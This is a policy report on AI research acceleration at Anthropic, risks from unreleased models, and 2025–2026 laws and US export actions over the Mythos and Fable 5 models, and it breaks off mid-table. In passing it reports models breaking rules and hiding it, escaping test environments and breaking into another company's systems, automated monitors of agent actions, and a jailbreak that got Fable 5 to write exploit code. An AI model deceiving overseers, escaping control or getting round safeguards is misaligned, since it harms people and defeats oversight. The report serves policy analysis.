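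- Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories.
- Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
- A separate copy of Claude graded the work on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 4 the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. At level 5 it needs nobody.

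No category reached level 5. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

The index's most obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own work, and a model may misjudge how much a person contributed, particularly when the person's thinking left no written record. The index also measures the share of work that AI leads, not its share of progress. If Claude led a thousand routine tasks while people made the three most important decisions, the index would be high but people would still be in charge. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, since a modest improvement could move many tasks from collaborating to leading at about the same time. Even so, a rise of that size in six months is hard to explain by grading errors alone.

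The September figures also give some idea of how much people can still supervise. One automatic system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Reviewing so few may be a sensible use of people's time if the automatic sorting is good, but it will not reveal much if the sorting is poor. Stix and colleagues' worry about human review falling behind now looks well founded, at least in terms of volume.

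The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

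A doubling matches the pace in Stix and colleagues' calculation, though METR measured benchmark scores instead of algorithmic efficiency. METR's main estimate from the benchmarks was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So the speed-up came from people working with AI, and the closed loop in which models build their successors had not begun. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

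Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason for a company worried about a race, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

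Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but an official who read only that would have had little idea how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

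### Whether faster research means faster effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but doubt that its effects will arrive as fast. People and organisations have to change before a new ability makes much difference, and they change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

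They use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years. They then ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, which may mean changing how regulators work.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence for automated research. Most evaluations use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the group sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced in the group's first trial of open-ended AI research. The same objection applies to METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks.

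This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory alone, but a weaker objection to the speed-up that METR measured, which happened while people still chose the direction. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and a company can go much faster if AI takes over that work.

The argument about slow organisations also counts mainly against the idea that a company with a secret model could quickly dominate the economy, since it would still need customers, factories, permits and trust. A thief does not have to wait for society to adapt, and neither does a model that sabotages research. An AI company may also face the fewest obstacles to using AI. Its staff understand the technology, and it owns the tools and doesn't need a regulator's approval, which may be why Anthropic could reorganise a quarter of its research work in half a year.

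Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they want society to invest in resilience so that it can withstand harm when the models' safeguards fail. If they are right about availability, a private monopoly on AI is unlikely. Governments could make that expectation less likely to hold by keeping the best models from the public.

### How well the pathways stand up

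The evidence for the five pathways is uneven, and most of them do not depend on secrecy.

| Pathway | Evidence by late 2026 | Can it also involve a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | METR argues from motive and opportunity | Yes; the weights of a product on sale are worth stealing too |
| Misuse by insiders | Mostly inference; the Grok 3 instruction is a mild and disputable example | Yes, though staff may have a version with fewer safeguards |
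| Misaligned model | Observed in mild forms, including Mythos's rule-breaking and the 2026 escapes from test environments; large-scale sabotage is inferred | Yes; a customer's agent can misbehave as well |
| Research beyond oversight | A speed-up observed at one company; runaway progress is inferred | Partly; rivals can do research with a model they buy |
| Outsized power | Inferred | Less easily, because others have the same model |

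The evidence is strongest for the early steps and almost absent for the catastrophes at the end. One would expect this pattern whether the danger is real and still ahead or much smaller than METR and Apollo fear, so further mild incidents will not by themselves show which is true. Evidence on whether incidents become harder to catch as models improve would be more informative, but the companies alone hold most of the data needed to find out. CSET describes the public evidence on automated research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

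The overlap between internal and released models supports the case for release checks. A test for misaligned behaviour can reveal a fault that the internal version shares, even if the test comes late. The overlap is smallest for the risk of concentrated power, where a ban on release could do the most harm.

The claim that risks begin before release is fairly well supported, but whether those risks are the largest depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control or a seizure of power is. These are the outcomes with the least direct evidence. Someone who is most afraid of terrorists using a public model to make a biological weapon could accept everything in METR's essay and still prioritize the release check.

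METR's recommendations do not depend on that ranking. METR wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training and avoid building models their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before a model goes into wide internal use. It also wants them to secure the weights, monitor their own agents, tell the public how they make these decisions, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. In 2025 nearly all of this was voluntary.

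## 2025 to 2026: what frontier AI laws and bills require of unreleased models

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August, and companies could sign a Code of Practice that explained how to meet them.

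Kwon and Casper compared these four regimes in January 2026. The drafters clearly considered internal dangers, since SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer's control and the federal bill directs evaluators to look for scheming. But Kwon and Casper concluded that all four regimes had inherited assumptions from product regulation, including that a company finishes developing something before anyone uses it. Internal use of an AI model does not fit these assumptions well, and they found three gaps as a result.

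### Where internal models slip through

The most obvious problem is scope. Both state laws expect a large developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Suppose twenty researchers try a new model in March, two hundred use it for coding in May, and by July the company cannot train its next model without it. The company could say extensive use began in July, while a regulator could say May. The answer might depend on hours of use, how many other systems the model connects to, or how much the company relies on its work.

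The second gap arises because a company assesses a model at one moment and then keeps changing it. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, and throughout February staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, the company doesn't have to disclose anything new. Staff can also copy one assessed model into several versions that develop separately. Paying customers want a stable product, so companies tend to release public models as distinct versions that someone can test.

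The third gap is that officials may not know which companies the law covers. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, which is more than any of the other regimes offers. But officials could compel that information only after establishing that the law applied to the developer, and they would need the information to establish that. A company could therefore run a very capable internal model for years in breach of its duty to take part, and officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

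Kwon and Casper recognise that these gaps have understandable causes. A model that writes code for its successor is both doing real work and part of a research project, so any line between the two will cover some harmless research or miss some risky work. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Laws could base duties on what a model does, for example whether it has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would still depend on the company to tell them. Duties that apply once a company has used a set amount of computing to run a model would be easier to verify, but they might track the danger less closely.

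### Three states, one template

Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law in July 2026, joining California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one template. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and count later fine-tuning towards the total. The laws apply to a company as soon as it starts training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

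The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The risk can come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition covers unreleased models.

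Under California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer has to do the following about internal use:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, how it reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use, and how it manages the risk that a model gets round oversight
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets
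- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so its promises about internal use become enforceable once published. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them vague.

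The most detailed public document that SB 53 requires, a transparency report with the results of risk assessments, is due only when a company deploys a model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for testing. A model that never leaves the company therefore needs no such report. Limited access can still count as deployment, and Anthropic probably deployed Mythos in this sense in April 2026, when it gave partner organisations access.

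All three states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model qualify only if they lead to death or injury. If a foreign government copied a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under this definition. The definition might also exclude a break-in by an internal model into another company's computers, like the one by an OpenAI model in July 2026, if nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic.

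A company may also have to report a model that deceives the company to defeat its monitoring, even if no harm follows. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some early versions of Mythos broke rules and hid it. Whether a similar case would have to be reported depends mostly on how serious the developer thinks it is, because nobody else will know about it.

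### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is weaker than the original in some ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

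The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California on unreleased models. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York, even privately, until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years. This helps regulators know whom to ask, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models.

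New York also requires summaries of internal risk every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly in both states, but California lets the company choose the schedule. New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The office can also write rules that require further reports. But the law has no whistleblower protections, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

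Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days.

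The audit covers the law's whole section on frameworks and internal-use summaries, so an auditor could compare a summary with the assessment behind it. This would partly address Kwon and Casper's complaint that regulators have to take such summaries on trust. But the auditor's task is to decide whether the company has complied, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The template is also still built around release. For example, the company must keep the unredacted audit for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which is hard to apply to a model it never deploys.

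Illinois requires a filing similar to New York's, but every year. Its 72-hour reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Its framework duty begins in 2028, but the statute does not delay the internal-use summaries, so those appear to be due from 2027.

### The company with nothing to sell

The revenue threshold can exempt companies that train very large models without releasing them. A company like Safe Superintelligence, with nothing to sell before its final product, could use investors' money to train models far above 10^26 operations while having almost no revenue. Unless it had a high-revenue affiliate, it would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries, make a filing or undergo an audit.

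A developer below the revenue threshold would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if it failed to report. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a company that keeps its best model to itself. It would be a fair proxy for danger in a law about products, because a company with little revenue usually has few customers to harm.

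Of the five pathways that METR and Apollo described, the state laws deal best with a model that escapes control and barely address people who use an obedient model to gain power. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover executives who used a secret model to outcompete every rival by lawful means, or who personally directed it in a cyberattack. The clause on attacks and crimes applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

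### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of how well it has worked. The summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's page for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and until then the public has no official account of what companies have reported.

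The most thorough review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It calls the law a critical first step and presents it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose enough for officials to check their claims.

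The review also shows that California still has to build much of its oversight. In November 2026 it was still advising the state on which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to sort incident reports. According to the review, California needed more capacity for evaluation, had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. All three weaknesses matter most for internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

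SB 53's clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. Two states have copied much of it, and both strengthened the provisions on unreleased models. This is some evidence that lawmakers pay attention to models before they go on sale.

### Whether the EU Act covers a model that nobody sells

The EU can impose much larger penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August.

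It is much less clear whether any of this applies to a model that stays inside a company. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the tools and interface that make it usable. A system comes under the Act when someone sells it or puts it into service, but for models, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market.

Kwon and Casper set out a route around this difficulty, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, one of the authors of *AI Behind Closed Doors*:

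1. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".
2. Staff rarely work with a bare model. They connect it to code, tools and company computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for models therefore apply, although nobody outside the company has used the model.

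Andrš (2026) took the same side in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in Lawfare in September 2026. By then, an internal research model at OpenAI had played the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argued that companies cannot assume AI systems they keep in-house are outside the law's scope, and she thought the question was especially important for systems that create their own successors.

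A company's best reply is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The company could say that its model is still an experiment, however many staff use it. The opposing reading is that the exemption ends when the model starts doing real work, because the company has then put it into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model built to study deception, but not one that helps develop a commercial product.

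The third step is the weakest part of the argument. A recital, which is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, guides judges but cannot create a duty on its own. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a private model to build the next version of its chatbot would struggle to qualify. A company with no product is more likely to qualify, so European law may have the same gap as the American state laws.

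On balance, the case for coverage looks stronger for companies that already sell AI, as nearly all frontier companies do. But Kwon and Casper described the key boundaries as untested, and the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August. Its response to the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may provide the first real answer about where those boundaries lie.

Legal coverage would not give officials a full view either. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. It also accounts for changes to a model better than the state laws do, since new tools or more computing can trigger a new assessment, though the company still judges whether a change is big enough to require one.

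Kwon and Casper add that a company owes its detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market, so for internal models officials would mostly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. But under the argument from Recital 97, internal use counts as placing a model on the market, so the detailed report should be due for internal models too. If a court accepted that argument, officials might see more than Kwon and Casper expect.

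### Two bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every developer of an advanced system to take part in its evaluations. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Because of that definition, a company that refused to take part but kept its model private would break the law without being affected by the ban.

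Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the original cosponsors. They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would set national standards for risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

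The bill's effect on unreleased models depends largely on whether those assessments cover internal use, as they do in the three states. If they do, the bill would extend the states' approach nationwide and require audits everywhere. If they don't, officials could end up knowing less than they do now, because the bill's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft of the broader proposal would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

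Alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to use the bill to regulate what happens inside AI companies. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he wanted to add rules on containing models and to have a committee take up the bill in September. But Congress is slow, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

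### Six months of private use

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, partly in New York and Illinois. Its staff use the model for AI research from January to June 2028, when all the state duties will be in force, and the company never releases it.

| Regime | What the company must do | Who learns about it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow a published framework; send about two summaries of internal risk | Emergency services office; the public sees only the framework | $1 million per violation |
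| New York | The same, plus a company filing before it develops or operates the model | Financial services department; the public also sees the company's name on a list | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
| Illinois | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency agency and auditor; the public also gets a redacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
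| EU, if the Act applies and the company has signed the Code | Assess risks as the model changes; keep a safety framework | AI Office, mostly at the level of procedures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Risk Evaluation Act, if passed | Take part in federal evaluation; hand over code, data and weights if asked | Department of Energy, if it knows to ask | A ban on release |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Risk framework, audit and risk assessments, so far as they cover internal use | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

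None of the three states requires the company to get anyone's approval before it starts using the model, and none of their laws sets out a procedure for ordering it to stop. The company has to tell officials about any risk assessment it makes, but it can send a short summary without the test results. If it ignored New York's filing rule for the whole six months, it would owe about $182,000 in daily fines plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

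The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market would also have little effect here, since the company does not want to sell the model. A large fine would hurt, and the Commission could probably find other ways to pressure a company that sells earlier models in Europe, but both the fine and the other pressure depend on the Commission winning the argument about scope.

After a serious incident, the company would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. Each state's form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Officials might then learn for the first time how capable the model was, though an employee could alert them earlier. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and its wider whistleblower law covers other staff. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be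 the only reliable source of information about violations, which makes the lack of similar protection in New York's law a weakness.

### Officials can look but not stop

Three states have passed laws that explicitly address internal use, so governments do not look only at release. Two of these states require a large developer to identify itself before it develops or operates a frontier model there. But officials still know far more about released models, and the strongest powers in these laws and bills mostly depend on a release. For an internal model, officials receive a summary that the company writes, and they have no clear power to act on it.

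Light duties may be the right choice for now. If the largest risks of internal use are unlikely or years away, collecting summaries is a sensible precaution that barely hinders research. It also gives officials a basis for stricter rules if evidence of risk grows. The approach is harder to defend if companies already replace their internal models too quickly for quarterly summaries to cover them.

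Timing also limits the laws' effect. When the president signed an order in June 2026 on reviewing new models before release, only one of the three state laws, SB 53, was in force. The federal government had the power to hold back a release, although the laws that gave officials the most information about unreleased models were state laws. SB 53 expressly lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but has no similar clause for the summaries of internal risk.

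## April to August 2026: Washington restricts access to new models

Anthropic had told federal officials about Mythos, so they did not need a state law to learn about it. On 7 April 2026, the company announced limited access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members used a version called Mythos Preview. Glasswing grew to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*.

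The announcement alarmed Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to the capital and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that this "got everyone really worried", though he conceded there was some truth in it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

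Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration after a dispute over military use of its models. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic listed both events in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

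The government first restricted access in the spring, when it vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to expand Glasswing. Officials were therefore deciding who could use an unreleased model before any executive order covered the subject.

### The June order

In May, the White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump called off a planned signing because he thought the draft was too burdensome, then signed a 30-day version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compares the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and finds only one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

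The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the review of new models under the heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure this with classified tests.
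2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks secured that language because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. He also defended the shorter window, which he thought would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

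The order counts the 30 days back from a model's first release to partners, not from its public release, as news reports often said. The partner release can come much earlier. Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April, so a 30-day window would have opened on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff began general use of the model. A 90-day window would have opened on 7 January, well before internal use. There may have been little to test in January, since Anthropic was still training the model. But the cut from 90 days to 30 made it less likely that officials would see a model before a company began using it internally.

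The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government finds one dangerous. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or if the NSA defined coverage narrowly. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract hackers.

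Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It told agencies to strengthen government networks within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate fixes for software flaws. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

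Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the new review process existed. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either product to any foreign national, including those in the United States and its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

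Export law can apply to people inside the United States through the idea of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Lutnick applied the same idea to the use of an AI model.

The ban applied to foreign users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both products for everyone that night. The shutdown did not cover all versions of Mythos. Some early Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

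After daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, citing "significant progress", and allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

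OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. It had shown the model to the government first, and at the government's request it limited the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. The government made this request without an export-control letter. OpenAI thought Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and fell below OpenAI's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default.

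Commerce withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

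### The jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Both sides agree on the basic events behind the June 12 letter. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

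They disagree about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and said the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in tests. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack.

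Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. But the claim is specific enough for others to check, and some outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had judged too weak to allow foreigners access.

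A real bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could be harmless because of how they are designed. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A trick that only gets these requests through technically defeats the safeguards but gains an attacker little. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, would be far more serious, and nobody had found one in Fable 5 by the end of June.

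Anthropic proposed to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because asking a model to fix some code is an obvious thing to try. Officials who focused on the technique's simplicity could reasonably have been more worried than engineers who compared its results with those of other models.

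Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Government pressure may have led Anthropic to fix a real vulnerability or to block routine work to settle the dispute, depending on how dangerous the original behaviour was.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter explained little, so the administration's fullest explanations came from an unnamed official and from Sacks. The official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

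The timing is consistent with this. Commerce lifted the controls two days before the 2 July deadline that the 2 June order had set for agencies to prioritise defending their networks. But Lutnick did not mention those defences when he ended the controls, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Sacks blamed Amodei. He said the administration asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and Amodei refused, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Anthropic described the dispute as a misunderstanding over a narrow finding that did not justify a recall. There is no public record of these conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic refused a clear request or was still asking for evidence when the letter arrived.

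Another reported reason was that officials suspected someone in China had gained access to Mythos. This would fit one of the letter's legal grounds, which concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic bars customers in China, and a spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Officials could have had this concern without sharing it, but then Anthropic would have had no chance to respond.

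It is also hard to test the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the existing quarrel made it difficult to tell whether officials were acting out of concern for safety or out of spite. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is the best evidence against a purely political motive, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the White House. But officials threatened Anthropic with penalties after its launch, whereas they made a request to OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. They may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the feud, or because it had already released its model when they became alarmed.

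### Who lost access inside Anthropic

The 12 June action affected internal use, which is unusual for a measure aimed at a product on sale. Until 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and until 30 June they needed one to use Fable 5.

| Group | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
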